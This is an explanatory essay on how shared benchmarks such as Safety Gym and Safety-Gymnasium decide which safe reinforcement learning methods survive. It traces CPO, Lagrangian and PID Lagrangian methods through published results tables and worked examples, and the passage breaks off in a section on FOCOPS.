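# How the arrival of a standard benchmark changes which AI safety methods survive

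## What is a shared benchmark, and how can it decide which methods survive?

In machine learning research, a shared benchmark is a fixed task, scoring rule and test procedure that many research groups use to compare their methods. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2025) traces the practice to the late 1980s, when DARPA, the US defence research agency, wanted to know whether the AI projects it paid for were making progress. DARPA set concrete problems, made the training data public and scored every entry on examples that the entrants had not seen. AI safety researchers now test methods intended to keep AI systems from causing harm in much the same way.

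Benchmarks also change the field they measure. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues, 2025), a review of about 100 critical studies, stresses that benchmarks influence how developers train and apply their models. This influence can decide which safety methods survive. Once most groups run the same test, they find that some older methods don't work and some neglected ones are good. Other methods disappear without ever being tried on the test.

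### Three fields that adopted shared tests

Reinforcement learning trains an agent by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible. OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019), which announced a benchmark suite of the same name, illustrates the safety problem with the example of a self-driving car that earns money for each trip and pays a fine for each collision. If the designer fixes the fine in advance and sets it too low, reckless driving pays better than careful driving. Constrained reinforcement learning instead fixes the acceptable collision rate and lets the algorithm adjust the fine. The algorithm looks for a policy π (a rule for choosing actions) that maximises R(π) subject to C(π) ≤ d, where R is the expected reward per episode, C is the expected cost per episode and d is the cost limit. A Lagrangian method maximises R(π) − λ(C(π) − d), raising the penalty weight λ when cost is above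 the limit and lowering it when cost is below. Constrained policy optimization (CPO), a 2017 algorithm, solves a small constrained problem at every update.

Research on adversarial robustness studies classifiers, usually of images. An adversarial example is an input that an attacker has changed slightly so that the model misclassifies it. For example, the model might label an image "truck" when a person still sees a cat. Researchers propose defences and report robust accuracy, the share of test inputs the model still classifies correctly under attack. The most direct defence, adversarial training, trains the model on attacked inputs. Any defence looks strong against a weak attack, so whoever picks the attack strongly influences the result.

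Work on language-model safety tries to stop chatbots and similar systems from giving dangerous help. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to answer a request its developers trained it to refuse. The usual score is the attack success rate, the share of attempts that produce the forbidden behaviour. A judge, which is either another model or a fixed rule, classifies which answers are harmful. Two related lines of work are unlearning, which tries to remove particular knowledge from a trained model, and steering, which changes a model's behaviour by altering its internal signals while it runs. Safety benchmarks have multiplied quickly. Eriksson and colleagues cite a survey in which about 46% of the safety benchmarks dated from 2023, with 15 more datasets appearing in the first two months of 2024.

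### The parts of a benchmark

Freiesleben and Zezulka list four components of a benchmark: a problem, a standard dataset split into training and evaluation parts, a metric and a public leaderboard. Safety benchmarks often also have a pass threshold, a threat model and baseline code. The choice of each can favour one method over another.

The choice of tasks can change which model ranks first. *The Benchmark Lottery* (Dehghani, Tay and colleagues, 2021) re-ranked about 55 models on SuperGLUE, a suite of eight language tasks, using smaller selections of those tasks. Across the 70 possible selections of four tasks, six different models came first. The format of the tasks can also favor one type of model. Seven of the eight tasks in GLUE, the predecessor of SuperGLUE, require a model to relate two or more pieces of text, which suits Transformers, a type of network with a built-in mechanism for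 such comparisons. In reinforcement learning, the task is an environment, a simulated world that produces the data as the agent acts, so choosing the environment also determines the data.

Rankings are not always this fragile. For ImageNet, the best-known image classification benchmark, Freiesleben and Zezulka collect evidence that the order of models stays nearly the same on other image datasets, even where scores drop sharply. A safety benchmark could behave like either SuperGLUE or ImageNet, so researchers have to check each one.

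Errors in a benchmark's data can distort its rankings. Dehghani and colleagues cite an audit that found wrong labels on 6% of ImageNet's validation images, and correcting such errors reordered models with similar scores. The choice of metric can have a larger effect. In research on recommender systems, methods changed rank when authors switched from one common accuracy measure to another. On Atari games, a popular test for reinforcement learning, a few games with enormous scores dominate the mean, so an algorithm that excels at those games does better on the mean than on the median.

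A pass threshold separates acceptable from unacceptable results. A strict threshold favours cautious methods, a loose one favours methods that maximise reward, and a badly placed one may favour none. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference* (2026), a single cost limit of 20 across all tasks pushed every method's return close to zero on two of them, and the experimenters could no longer tell the methods apart. A threat model defines what an attacker may change and know. If it allows only small changes to pixel values, a defence against rotated images gets no credit for handling them.

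Baseline code is the set of existing methods that ships with the benchmark, ready to run, which gives those methods an advantage. A leaderboard sorts entries by score and tends to hide whatever the score omits, so a model can rank first even if it is too slow or expensive to be of much use to anyone.

### Filtered, revived and buried

A method is *filtered* when researchers drop it because a fair test showed that it does not do what its inventors claimed. It is *revived* when a benchmark shows that an older or simpler method is strong and researchers return to it. It is *buried* when researchers drop it even though no one has shown that it fails, usually because the benchmark could not run or score it.

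Filtered and buried methods both stop appearing in new papers, but only a filtered method has evidence against it, in the form of a recorded failure under reasonable conditions. A buried method may be useless or may be better than everything on the leaderboard, and the benchmark gives no reason to believe either.

What counts as reasonable is open to dispute. Ray, Achiam and Amodei tuned their algorithms by hand in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, the paper that introduced Safety Gym, and warned readers not to take the results as the best that each class of algorithm could do. Losing with poor settings is only weak evidence against a method. Older methods often revive because new papers had been comparing their own methods with weak baselines. Dehghani and colleagues cite an earlier analysis that attributed a decade of stagnation in search engine research to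 papers that did not compare their methods with the strongest available baselines.

### Five routes of selection

The most obvious way a shared benchmark can decide which methods survive is by making their results comparable. Without one, each author picks the environment, the metric and the competing methods, and may leave out unflattering experiments, so two papers can both report success without contradicting each other. Safe reinforcement learning was in this state before 2019. According to Ray and colleagues, some groups judged methods by the spikes in their cost curves, while others counted how often an agent entered an undesired state. A shared benchmark takes these choices away from the author, so a weak method is compared with its rivals on a test its author did not choose. This requires a shared procedure as well as a shared task. Hundreds of papers used the same collection of Atari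 games, but some ran 49 games and others 57, and some ended a training episode when the agent lost a life while others waited for the end of the game. When the procedure is the same, the comparison filters out weak methods, which is the best argument for having benchmarks.

A benchmark can also affect which methods survive through its interface, the form in which it provides information and accepts answers. Safety Gym reports a reward and a cost at each step and takes an action in return. A method that needs something else, such as a human supervisor who can step in, requires extra engineering before it can run. If nobody does that work, the method gets no score, and after a few years without scores it drops out of discussion.

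In *Stochastic Decision Horizons for Survival-Based Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, Milosevic, Franz and colleagues (2026) adapted their method to a benchmark that measures safety differently. Their method treats every safety violation as a chance that the episode ends. It multiplies the current reward, and the weight on all future rewards, by a number between 0 and 1 that shrinks as violations grow. The benchmark, Safety Gymnasium (the successor to Safety Gym), instead adds up cost over the episode and compares the total with a budget d. The team therefore converted the budget into a per-step threshold of d(1 − γ), where γ is the discount factor that makes later rewards count for less (with γ at 0.99, a budget of 25 becomes 0.25 per step). They also had to add a constant to the rewards, because their theory does not allow negative ones. On one task, a variant of the method with a fixed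 penalty setting either broke the cost limit or lost most of its reward. According to their theory, this happened because the two ways of accounting for harm don't match, so the bad score is at best partial evidence against the method. The team left out methods that forbid unsafe actions outright, because those methods aim at a stronger guarantee. That is sensible for one paper, but if every paper does the same, those methods will be forgotten.

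Public code helps a method survive as a baseline because new papers need comparisons, and the easiest comparison is with code that already runs. Each paper therefore adds more results for the same few methods, readers come to see those methods as the standard set, and the next author copies the list. OpenAI released the code for its Safety Gym experiments, which included Lagrangian methods and CPO. Seven years later, Liu, Zhang and Cong (2026), in *SGPC*, still compare their new algorithm with Lagrangian methods and CPO. Methods without public code tend to be left out. According to a footnote in *SB-TRPO* (2025), the code for several algorithms that switch between increasing reward and reducing safety violations is not available, so rerunning them takes a lot of work, however good they are. Surviving as a baseline has limited value, though, since a method can stay in the results tables for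 years mainly as something for new work to beat.

Reviewers also press authors to use shared benchmarks and score well on them. Dehghani and colleagues describe two familiar complaints, that the authors did not test on a certain dataset or did not beat the best score on it. Freiesleben and Zezulka adopt the phrase "iron rule" for the expectation that a new algorithm should outperform the state of the art on a relevant benchmark. The evidence that reviewers drive the choice of benchmark is suggestive but not conclusive. Dehghani and colleagues checked papers with more than 500 citations that proposed improvements to pretrained language models, and every one used GLUE. But authors might choose GLUE simply because they want comparable numbers. The expectation of beating the best score does seem clearly harder on new kinds of methods, because established ones have years of tuning and benchmark-specific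 tricks behind them, and a new method may be unable to use those tricks. Some language-processing conferences have responded by telling reviewers that failing to beat the best score is not a valid reason for rejection.

The last route is the least visible because it operates before anyone runs an experiment. A benchmark has to turn a vague aim such as "safety" into one formal definition. In 2019, Ray and colleagues at OpenAI acknowledged that the field had not agreed on how to define safe exploration formally. They proposed constrained reinforcement learning and argued against several alternatives. One alternative calls an agent safe if it can always return from any state it enters, so that every mistake is reversible. They objected that this also rules out good actions that are irreversible. The objection is fair, but once the benchmark scores only reward and cost, a method built to keep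 mistakes reversible gets no credit for it.

The constraint C(π) ≤ d limits the average cost, so *Survey and Tutorial of Reinforcement Learning Methods in Process Systems Engineering* (2025) describes the safety guarantee as only statistical. An agent with a cost of 0 in nine episodes and 200 in the tenth averages 20, which meets a limit of 25. The limit can also become a convention. Ray and colleagues deliberately left the limit out of the Safety Gym environments so that the human designer could choose one, but used 25 in their own experiments. In 2026, Liu and colleagues used 25 as the default on all eight of their tasks, and *Reachability-Aware Diffusion Policy Optimization* (2026) used it as the standard limit on ten tasks.

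### An invented example

Three imaginary methods, with invented figures, can show how much a single number matters. Method A earns a reward of 80 at a cost of 30, method B earns 60 at a cost of 26, and method C earns 40 at a cost of 20. Suppose they are scored by the rule Milosevic and colleagues use to read their results, which is to check first which methods respect the cost limit and then compare reward among those that do.

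| Cost limit | Methods that pass | Winner |
|---|---|---|
| 19 | none | none |
| 25 | C | C |
| 26 | B, C | B |
| 30 | A, B, C | A |

With a limit of 25, only C passes, and a reader would conclude that A and B are unsafe. With a limit of 30, A wins with twice C's reward. The methods are the same in every row. If later papers take up only the winner, the choice between 25 and 30 decides which line of research continues.

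Unlike in this example, real algorithms usually receive the cost limit as an input to training, so A, trained with a limit of 25, would probably behave more cautiously than it does here. But even when algorithms are retrained for each limit, the choice of limit can still change which one wins. Liu and colleagues trained seven algorithms separately for limits of 25, 15 and 5 on a task in which a simulated robot drives to a series of goals while avoiding hazards. An existing algorithm called CVPO earned the highest reward at all three limits, with average costs of 24.9, 17.8 and 7.3. Under the pass-first rule, CVPO wins at 25 but fails at 15 and 5, where the winner is TD3-PID, a Lagrangian method that adjusts its penalty with a technique from control engineering. CVPO passes at 25 by only 0.1, while its cost had a standard deviation of about 25.

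A looser limit doesn't help every algorithm, either. *OmniPiano* (2026), a benchmark in which simulated robot hands play the piano, tests two algorithms at four cost limits. CPO played more accurately under the two looser limits than under the two stricter ones, but CUP's average accuracy was lowest at the loosest limit.

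## How did Safety Gym overturn the ranking of safe reinforcement learning algorithms?

Before Safety Gym was released in November 2019, groups working on safe reinforcement learning mostly tested their algorithms on tasks they chose themselves. The closest thing to a common test was a 2017 set of small grid worlds, and Ray and colleagues point out that only one of those measured safe exploration, which means learning by trial and error without doing unacceptable harm in the process. At the time, CPO looked better than the simpler Lagrangian method because it came with a theoretical guarantee and had won the direct comparison in its own paper, but results on Safety Gym reversed that ranking.

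Both algorithms look for the policy that maximizes expected reward R while keeping expected cost C at or below the limit d. In Safety Gym, a step has a cost of 1 if the agent does something unsafe and 0 otherwise. The algorithms differ mainly in how they choose λ, the penalty for each unit of cost.

### The Lagrangian method

The Lagrangian method turns the constrained problem into a contest between two quantities:

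max over θ, min over λ ≥ 0, of R(θ) − λ(C(θ) − d)

θ stands for the parameters of the agent's neural network. The inner minimisation is what enforces the limit. If C is above d, a larger λ always makes the total smaller, without any floor, so a policy that breaks the limit can never be the best choice for θ. If C is below d, the minimising λ is zero and only reward counts.

Real implementations don't solve the inner problem. They improve the policy a little under the current λ, measure the cost, and then adjust λ:

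λ ← max(0, λ + α(C − d))

With a learning rate α of 0.01 and a limit of 25, a measured cost of 65 raises λ by 0.4. The new value carries over to the next update.

The drawback is that λ adjusts with a delay, so an agent that suddenly learns a faster and riskier way of moving can break the limit for many updates before λ rises enough to correct it. In theory the method reaches a policy that stays within the limit by the end of training, but it doesn't guarantee that earlier policies will.

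### How CPO works

Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017), in *Constrained Policy Optimization*, set out to keep every policy during training close to the limit. They started from trust region policy optimization (TRPO), a standard algorithm that ignores cost, and added a constraint to each update. One update of CPO goes like this:

1. The agent acts under its current policy, and the algorithm uses the data to estimate how reward and cost would change if the policy changed slightly.
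2. These estimates are reliable only near the current policy, since that policy produced the data. CPO therefore considers only new policies inside a "trust region", where the average KL divergence from the old policy (a measure of how much the action probabilities differ) is at most δ.
3. Inside the trust region, CPO approximates reward and cost by straight lines. If x is the change in the network's parameters, it maximises gᵀx subject to C − d + bᵀx ≤ 0 and ½xᵀHx ≤ δ. The vectors g and b are the gradients of reward and cost, and the matrix H measures how strongly a change in the parameters changes the policy's behaviour.
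4. With a single cost constraint, this simplified problem has an exact solution, a step in the direction H⁻¹(g − λb). The penalty λ comes out of the solution, so CPO computes it afresh at every update. When the limit is not in danger, λ is zero and the step is an ordinary TRPO step.
5. If no step inside the trust region would bring the predicted cost under the limit, CPO ignores reward and takes a step that only reduces cost.
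6. The straight lines are approximations, so CPO checks the proposed step against the original estimates from the data and shortens it until it passes.

Suppose the current cost is 23 and the limit is 25. CPO accepts steps that it predicts will add at most 2 units of cost. If a step actually adds 12, the next policy has a cost of 35, and CPO does not measure this until it collects the next batch of data.

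Achiam and colleagues proved a bound on how large such a violation can be:

new cost ≤ d + √(2δ) · γ · ε / (1 − γ)²

γ is the discount factor, and ε is the largest change in expected future cost that the new policy's choice of action causes in any state. This is what they mean by near-satisfaction of the constraint. The bound is loose, though. With the illustrative values γ = 0.99 and δ = 0.01, the extra term is about 1,400ε. If each step costs at most 1, the total discounted cost can never exceed 100, so the bound rules nothing out unless ε is below roughly 0.07. It also applies to the exact solution of the trust-region problem, which the practical algorithm only approximates. Achiam and colleagues knew about this gap and added a safety margin called cost shaping. They trained a model to predict whether the agent would soon enter an unsafe state and added the predicted probability to the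 cost.

### The comparison of 2017

The 2017 paper tested CPO on two tasks. In Circle, the agent earns reward for running in a wide circle but must stay inside a safe area narrower than the circle. In Gather, it collects green apples and avoids red bombs. The team trained a point mass and a four-legged "ant" on both tasks and a simple humanoid only on Circle, for five combinations in all. They repeated the training with five random seeds for each point-mass combination and ten for each of the others.

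Achiam and colleagues compared CPO with primal-dual optimization, a Lagrangian method. To make the comparison fair, they gave it the same trust-region updates as CPO. CPO brought cost almost directly to the limit on all five tasks and held it there. The Lagrangian method usually met the limit in the end, but often overcorrected or undercorrected on the way. When it trained the ant on the Circle task, cost was roughly acceptable until the ant learned to run, at around iteration 350, and then spiked. Starting the method's multiplier λ at 1,000 instead of 0 prevented violations in the point-mass tasks but could reduce reward substantially.

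A fixed penalty did worse still. On the ant's Circle task, agents trained with a penalty of 1 incurred very high costs, while those trained with a penalty of 5 never learned to earn reward. The case for adjusting the penalty automatically was therefore strong, but the case for CPO's way of doing so rested on five tasks that its inventors had chosen, and mostly on the shape of the learning curves. For four of the five tasks, the cost in those curves also included the shaping term, because CPO constrained the combined quantity.

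### What Safety Gym measures

Safety Gym has three simulated robots. Point slides and turns on a plane, Car has two independently driven wheels, and Doggo walks on four legs with twelve controllable joints. Each robot has three possible tasks: moving to a series of goals, pressing the correct buttons, and pushing a box to a series of goals. Each pairing of robot and task has two constrained levels, one with some unsafe objects and one crowded with them, making 18 environments. Another nine environments have no constraints and are for debugging.

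The unsafe objects include danger zones on the ground, fragile vases, fixed pillars and moving "gremlins". The simulator rearranges them at the start of every episode, so an agent can't succeed by memorising a route. An episode lasts 1,000 steps, so a cost limit of 25 allows unsafe contact on 2.5% of steps.

Ray and colleagues compared five algorithms. Two were unconstrained: TRPO and proximal policy optimization (PPO), a simpler algorithm that also keeps policy updates small. The other three were CPO and Lagrangian versions of TRPO and PPO. The team trained each algorithm with three random seeds per environment, for a total of 54 runs per algorithm, compared with 40 for CPO in 2017. The main gain over 2017 was therefore the variety of tasks, since each task had fewer repetitions.

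They reported three metrics:

- *Return* is the average reward per episode at the end of training.
- *Violation* is the amount by which the average cost per episode exceeds the limit at the end of training, and is zero if the cost is under the limit.
- *Cost rate* is the average cost per step over the whole of training.

The third metric, cost rate, matters because an agent that learns in the real world does damage while it is still learning. But Ray and colleagues acknowledge that a run whose cost fluctuates widely can have the same cost rate as a steady one.

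To average results across different environments, "Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning" divided each metric by its value for unconstrained PPO. For example, if the cost limit is 25 and PPO has a cost of 125, PPO exceeds the limit by 100, and an algorithm with a normalized violation of 0.6 exceeds it by 60.

### The results of 2019

These are the averages over all 18 environments:

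| Algorithm | Return | Violation | Cost rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO (unconstrained) | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| TRPO (unconstrained) | 1.094 | 1.132 | 1.004 |
| CPO | 0.784 | 0.593 | 0.646 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 0.24 | 0.026 | 0.245 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 0.331 | 0.018 | 0.265 |

CPO removed only about 40% of PPO's excess cost, while the Lagrangian methods removed more than 97% of it. Ray and colleagues stated that this contradicted the 2017 result, and OpenAI, in its announcement, called Lagrangian methods "surprisingly better than CPO, overturning a previous result in the field".

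But CPO's return was also more than twice that of either Lagrangian method, so the ranking depends on the rule used to compare them. Under the pass-first rule that Ray and colleagues used, every agent that breaks the limit is strictly worse than every agent that respects it. Among agents that respect it, one beats another if it has a higher return or a lower cost rate and is at least as good on the other measure. For averages over many environments, they required violation to be zero or within noise of zero. They accepted the Lagrangian methods' violations of 0.018 and 0.026 as close enough, but CPO's 0.593 was clearly too high. CPO therefore ranks below both Lagrangian methods despite its higher return. The rule doesn't rank those two against each other, because TRPO-Lagrangian has the higher return and PPO-Lagrangian the lower cost rate.

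A softer rule could give a different winner. Suppose each algorithm's score is its return minus w times its violation. On the averages above, unconstrained TRPO wins if w is below about 0.58, CPO wins between 0.58 and 0.79, and TRPO-Lagrangian wins above that. CPO is therefore best only for a reader who gives violations moderate weight, which is a poor result for an algorithm designed to respect a limit. The strict rule is reasonable here, since CPO received the limit as an input and missed it by a wide margin.

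The averages for each robot show what the Lagrangian methods gave up:

| Robot | CPO return | CPO violation | TRPO-Lagrangian return | TRPO-Lagrangian violation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point | 1.005 | 0.353 | 0.565 | 0.014 |
| Car | 0.794 | 0.361 | 0.374 | 0.022 |
| Doggo | 0.552 | 1.065 | 0.054 | 0.019 |

With Point, TRPO-Lagrangian made respectable progress on the task at close to the permitted cost. With Doggo, it earned almost no reward, and PPO-Lagrangian's average return was 0.0. A robot that makes no progress toward its goals can easily meet the cost limit, so the Lagrangian methods won on Doggo without learning the task. CPO exceeded the limit on Doggo by slightly more than unconstrained PPO did, and earned about half as much reward. Ray and colleagues concluded that none of the constrained algorithms they tried could reliably learn safe walking.

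### Why CPO missed the limit

Ray and colleagues blamed errors in CPO's approximations and inferred that the new environments were harder than those in the 2017 paper. *Exploration and Safety in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Achiam, 2021) gives a little more evidence. CPO constrains an estimate of the next policy's cost, and in the Safety Gym runs that estimate stayed under the limit while the actual cost exceeded it. The optimisation was apparently working, but the estimate it relied on had become inaccurate.

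This also suggests why the cruder Lagrangian method could do better. It doesn't need to forecast whether the next policy will meet the limit. If the policy keeps breaking the limit for any reason, including bad approximations, λ keeps rising until the cost comes down. CPO also measures cost at each update, but it discards the old λ each time, so if its forecasts are consistently too optimistic, no correction builds up. Calculating the penalty afresh was supposed to be CPO's advantage, but it may have made the algorithm fragile. This explanation remains an inference because the 2019 experiments did not isolate the mechanism.

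The verdict calls for some caution because Ray and colleagues tuned the algorithms by hand and left out cost shaping. In 2017, shaping had almost completely made up for CPO's approximation errors, although CPO came close to respecting the limits even without it. The margin that shaping adds could matter more on harder tasks. Still, CPO fell well short in nearly every environment, which was enough to count it as filtered, at least in the form that Safety Gym tested.

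### The inventor's own account

Joshua Achiam was the lead author of the CPO paper and also co-wrote the Safety Gym paper, which lists him and Alex Ray as equal contributors. He knew CPO as well as anyone and had good reason to want it to win, so the result is more credible than most comparisons of its kind. The usual worry about a new benchmark is that its creators run rival methods badly, either because they lack the expertise or because they want those methods to lose.

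Achiam's doctoral thesis, which reprints both papers as chapters, shows how the result changed his view. The 2017 paper says that CPO "generally outperforms" the Lagrangian baseline at enforcing constraints. In the thesis, he limits the claim to "these experiments" and adds that the comparisons were qualitative and the story is complicated. The paper also argued that starting with a high penalty is not an adequate fix for the Lagrangian method in general. In the thesis, he concedes that it was enough in the experiment and says only that it may not be adequate elsewhere. He writes that Safety Gym exposed the limits of CPO and "inspires us to press in a different direction". In the acknowledgements, he thanks Dario Amodei, the third author of the Safety Gym paper, for challenging him to discard broken ideas and accept what experiments reveal, though he doesn't say which ideas.

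Achiam then turned to repairing the Lagrangian method. He wanted to combine its reliability across tasks with CPO's quick reactions, without relying on CPO's approximations.

### The PID Lagrangian method

*Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods* (Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel, 2020) treated the choice of λ as a control engineering problem. The cost limit is like the target temperature of a heating system, the measured cost is like the thermometer reading, and λ is the control the system turns up or down.

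In these terms, the ordinary Lagrangian update is an "integral" controller, because λ is a running total of past deviations from the limit. Such controllers tend to oscillate. While cost is above the limit, λ keeps rising, so it peaks just as cost returns to the limit. The penalty is then too high, so the agent becomes overcautious and cost falls well below the limit. This shrinks λ, and the agent becomes reckless again. Stooke and colleagues found that the ordinary method produced oscillations or slow-settling overshoot in most Safety Gym environments.

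Their remedy was a PID controller, a standard device in industry whose name stands for proportional, integral and derivative:

λ = max(0, K_P·Δ + K_I·I + K_D·∂)

Δ is the current cost minus the limit. I is the running total of Δ, kept at or above zero. ∂ is the rise in cost since an earlier measurement, or zero if cost has fallen. Each K value sets the strength of one term, and setting K_P and K_D to zero gives the ordinary Lagrangian method.

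To see the difference, suppose the limit is 25, the previous cost was 25 and the running total is 30. The strengths are K_P = 0.1, K_I = 0.01 and K_D = 0.1.

| Measured cost | Δ | I | ∂ | λ, integral term only | λ, all three terms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 5 | 35 | 5 | 0.35 | 1.35 |
| 40 | 15 | 50 | 10 | 0.50 | 3.00 |
| 24 | −1 | 49 | 0 | 0.49 | 0.39 |

The integral term alone barely changes when cost jumps from 30 to 40 or when cost comes back under control. The full controller more than doubles the penalty immediately and lowers it as soon as cost is under control. Real cost measurements are much noisier than the ones in this example, so Stooke and colleagues smoothed the proportional and derivative terms.

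They also gave a mathematical reason to expect the improvement. In a simplified continuous-time model, training under the ordinary update behaves like a weight on a spring. The proportional term adds β∇C∇Cᵀ to the matrix that describes friction, where ∇C is the gradient of the cost and β is the strength of the term. This addition is never negative, so it can damp the swings but not amplify them.

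In the thesis, Achiam shows that adding a squared penalty to the Lagrangian, a technique from 1969, leads to the same combination of proportional and integral control, so the derivative term was the more novel addition. The PID method is a good example of revival because Safety Gym led researchers back to a simple baseline, and much of the repair came from ideas that optimisation researchers and engineers had used for decades.

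### How well the repair worked

Stooke and colleagues tested their controllers on top of PPO in four Safety Gym environments, one with the Point robot, one with Car and two with Doggo. On a Doggo task with buttons, the proportional term damped the oscillations at cost limits of 50, 100, 150 and 200. The derivative term removed overshoot and could slow the rise of cost as it approached the limit, which would give a human supervisor more time to step in.

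The most useful finding was that the proportional term makes the method less sensitive to tuning. With the ordinary method, a faster learning rate for λ also gets rid of the oscillations, but λ then jumps between extremes and the agent earns less reward. With the proportional term, the agent kept relatively high returns and low violations over a wide range of learning rates. In all four environments, the total violation during training went down for learning rates below 0.1. This robustness is valuable because hand-tuning can affect which algorithm performs best.

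Stooke and colleagues called their results a new state of the art on Safety Gym. Their improvement over the ordinary Lagrangian method is convincing because they ran both under the same conditions, but their comparison with the 2019 numbers is weaker because the conditions differed. They used four of the 18 environments, with cost limits of 25, 50 and up to 200, where Ray and colleagues had used 25 throughout. Their networks were larger and had a memory component. For safety during training, they counted only the cost above the limit, although the 2019 paper, which Achiam co-wrote, had argued for counting all cost. They also didn't run CPO. Eight months after the benchmark's release, researchers close to it were already using its environments without its full test procedure.

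*Saute RL* (2022), a paper from another team, compared the PID version with TRPO-Lagrangian on its own set of tasks and found no significant difference, even after considerable tuning. On a task in which a car drives to a goal, the PID version had a lower average safety cost during training (13.7, against 16.7 for TRPO-Lagrangian), but its worst 1% of episodes had safety costs of at least 83, against at least 64 for TRPO-Lagrangian.

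## Did the verdict against constrained policy optimization hold up?

Later tests support only part of the 2019 verdict. CPO has rarely been the best method since then, so researchers had good reason to try others. But how far it exceeds the cost limit depends heavily on the code, the tasks and the limit. In one recent comparison, it was safer than the Lagrangian methods that had beaten it.

The 2019 test relied on hand-tuned settings and three random seeds, and it left out CPO's cost shaping. Other teams have since run CPO with new code and on new tasks, which partly makes up for the tuning and the few seeds. But they compared CPO with other algorithms and didn't test it both with and without cost shaping, so their results don't show how much the omission mattered.

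### The same algorithm with new code

In *Safety-Gymnasium*, Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2023) released the successor to Safety Gym and a library of 16 safe reinforcement learning algorithms called SafePO. They checked their code by comparing it on ten tasks with older implementations, including the one OpenAI released with Safety Gym. In the table below, cost is divided by the limit of 25, so any value above 1 breaks the limit. Reward is a share of what unconstrained PPO earned.

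| Task | CPO's cost, OpenAI code | CPO's cost, SafePO | CPO's reward, OpenAI code | CPO's reward, SafePO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointGoal1 | 1.99 | 1.10 | 0.81 | 0.78 |
| CarGoal1 | 2.49 | 1.63 | 0.94 | 0.78 |
| PointButton1 | 3.01 | 1.61 | 0.70 | 0.12 |
| CarButton1 | 3.65 | 1.75 | 0.34 | 0.08 |

On PointGoal1, about 90% of the excess cost disappeared and the reward hardly changed. Much of CPO's failure on that task therefore came from the code or its settings, not from the algorithm. On the two button tasks, reward collapsed along with cost, which is less encouraging because a robot that presses few buttons also runs into few hazards. CPO still broke the cost limit on all four tasks. On the other six, where a robot must run without exceeding a speed limit, the new version always stayed within the limit, while OpenAI's version broke it on three.

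The new code did not help every algorithm. PPO-Lagrangian's cost on PointGoal1 rose from 0.77 with OpenAI's code to 1.50 with SafePO, so it looks safer than CPO on that task with the first and more dangerous with the second. Ji and colleagues also divided average reward by average cost over all ten tasks. With OpenAI's code, CPO scored 0.27, TRPO-Lagrangian 0.40 and PPO-Lagrangian 0.41. With SafePO, CPO scored 0.56, TRPO-Lagrangian 0.51 and PPO-Lagrangian 0.64, so the gap of 2019 had mostly closed. The ratio is a crude measure, since it keeps rising as cost falls below the limit, and the team had an interest in showing that its own library worked well.

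The team then ran SafePO's algorithms on a wider set of 20 navigation tasks. CPO and TRPO-Lagrangian each stayed within the limit on eight, and PPO-Lagrangian on 14. Under the pass-first rule, CPO won three tasks and each of the two Lagrangian methods won four. The biggest change was on Doggo, the four-legged robot. CPO had done worst there in 2019, but this time it stayed within the limit on three of the four tasks. On two of those, it earned 30% and 46% of unconstrained PPO's reward.

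Ji and colleagues also found that PPO-Lagrangian's cost swung more widely around the limit during training than CPO's. This agrees with the learning curves in the 2017 paper, so the original claim that CPO is steadier may have been right, even though the claim that it enforces limits better was wrong.

### Scheduling problems and a limit of zero

*SafeOR-Gym* (Ramanujam, Elyoumi and colleagues, 2025) moved the test from robots to operations research, which covers planning problems such as running power plants, managing inventory and scheduling maintenance. It compared eight algorithms on eight such problems. CPO met the cost limit on four, second only to TRPO-Lagrangian with five. FOCOPS, a successor to CPO, met it on three. Three algorithms that learn from stored data collected under older policies each met it on only one or two.

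But CPO was not the best choice on any problem. To compare algorithms without deciding in advance how much safety matters relative to reward, Ramanujam and colleagues scored each one as αR − (1 − α)C, where R and C are reward and violation rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. They tried 101 values of α from 0 to 1 and, for each problem, chose the algorithm that scored highest over the largest part of that range. TRPO-Lagrangian was best on three problems and FOCOPS on two. Ramanujam and colleagues attribute CPO's poor results to updates that are too conservative, which is nearly the opposite of the complaint in 2019.

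The contrast is even greater in *SB-TRPO*, which sets the cost limit to zero and proposes a new algorithm for that setting. It reports the share of episodes without violations and a "safe reward" that counts the reward from every unsafe episode as zero. Its experiments use five seeds and SafePO's code with the default settings.

| Task | CPO, safe episodes | CPO, safe reward | TRPO-Lagrangian, safe episodes | TRPO-Lagrangian, safe reward |
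|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car Circle | 99% | 0.96 | 81% | 11 |
| Point Push | 77% | −1.2 | 78% | −0.49 |
| Car Push | 93% | −1.3 | 89% | −0.19 |
| Point Goal | 86% | −1.3 | 79% | 0.09 |
| Car Goal | 82% | −0.73 | 75% | 0.23 |
| Hopper Velocity | 100% | 880 | 60% | 72 |
| Swimmer Velocity | 99% | −3.8 | 33% | 1.3 |

With a limit of zero, CPO was safer than TRPO-Lagrangian on six of the seven tasks and safer than PPO-Lagrangian on all seven, but its safe reward was negative on five. This mostly reversed the 2019 result, in which CPO earned more reward and the Lagrangian methods were safer.

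The likely reason is that CPO ignores reward whenever it can't reach the limit in one update, which happens often when the limit is zero. On Car Circle, the measured angle between CPO's updates and the direction that would raise reward fastest was mostly around 90 degrees or more, so most updates did almost nothing for reward or lowered it.

*SB-TRPO* also gives a small example in which CPO provably gets stuck. A reward lies behind a door, and one of the actions available there is unsafe. The best policy is to go through the door and avoid that action. But staying outside also reduces cost, at first at least as efficiently as learning to avoid the unsafe action. If the agent starts out going through the door half the time, CPO never gets more than half of the possible reward. SB-TRPO relaxes CPO by requiring only a fraction β of the largest cost reduction available at each update, and it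 uses the remaining freedom to improve reward. Setting β to 1 gives CPO again.

Lagrangian methods have a different problem when the limit is zero. Cost can never fall below the limit, so the penalty weight λ can only rise, and the result depends heavily on λ's initial value.

### FOCOPS and P3O

CPO's central idea outlived its reputation. FOCOPS (first order constrained optimization in policy space), which Zhang, Vuong and Ross published in 2020, starts from almost the same trust-region problem as CPO. Instead of approximating it with straight lines, FOCOPS first solves it for an ideal policy that doesn't have to come from any particular network:

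ideal(a|s) ∝ old(a|s) · exp((A_R − λA_C) / τ)

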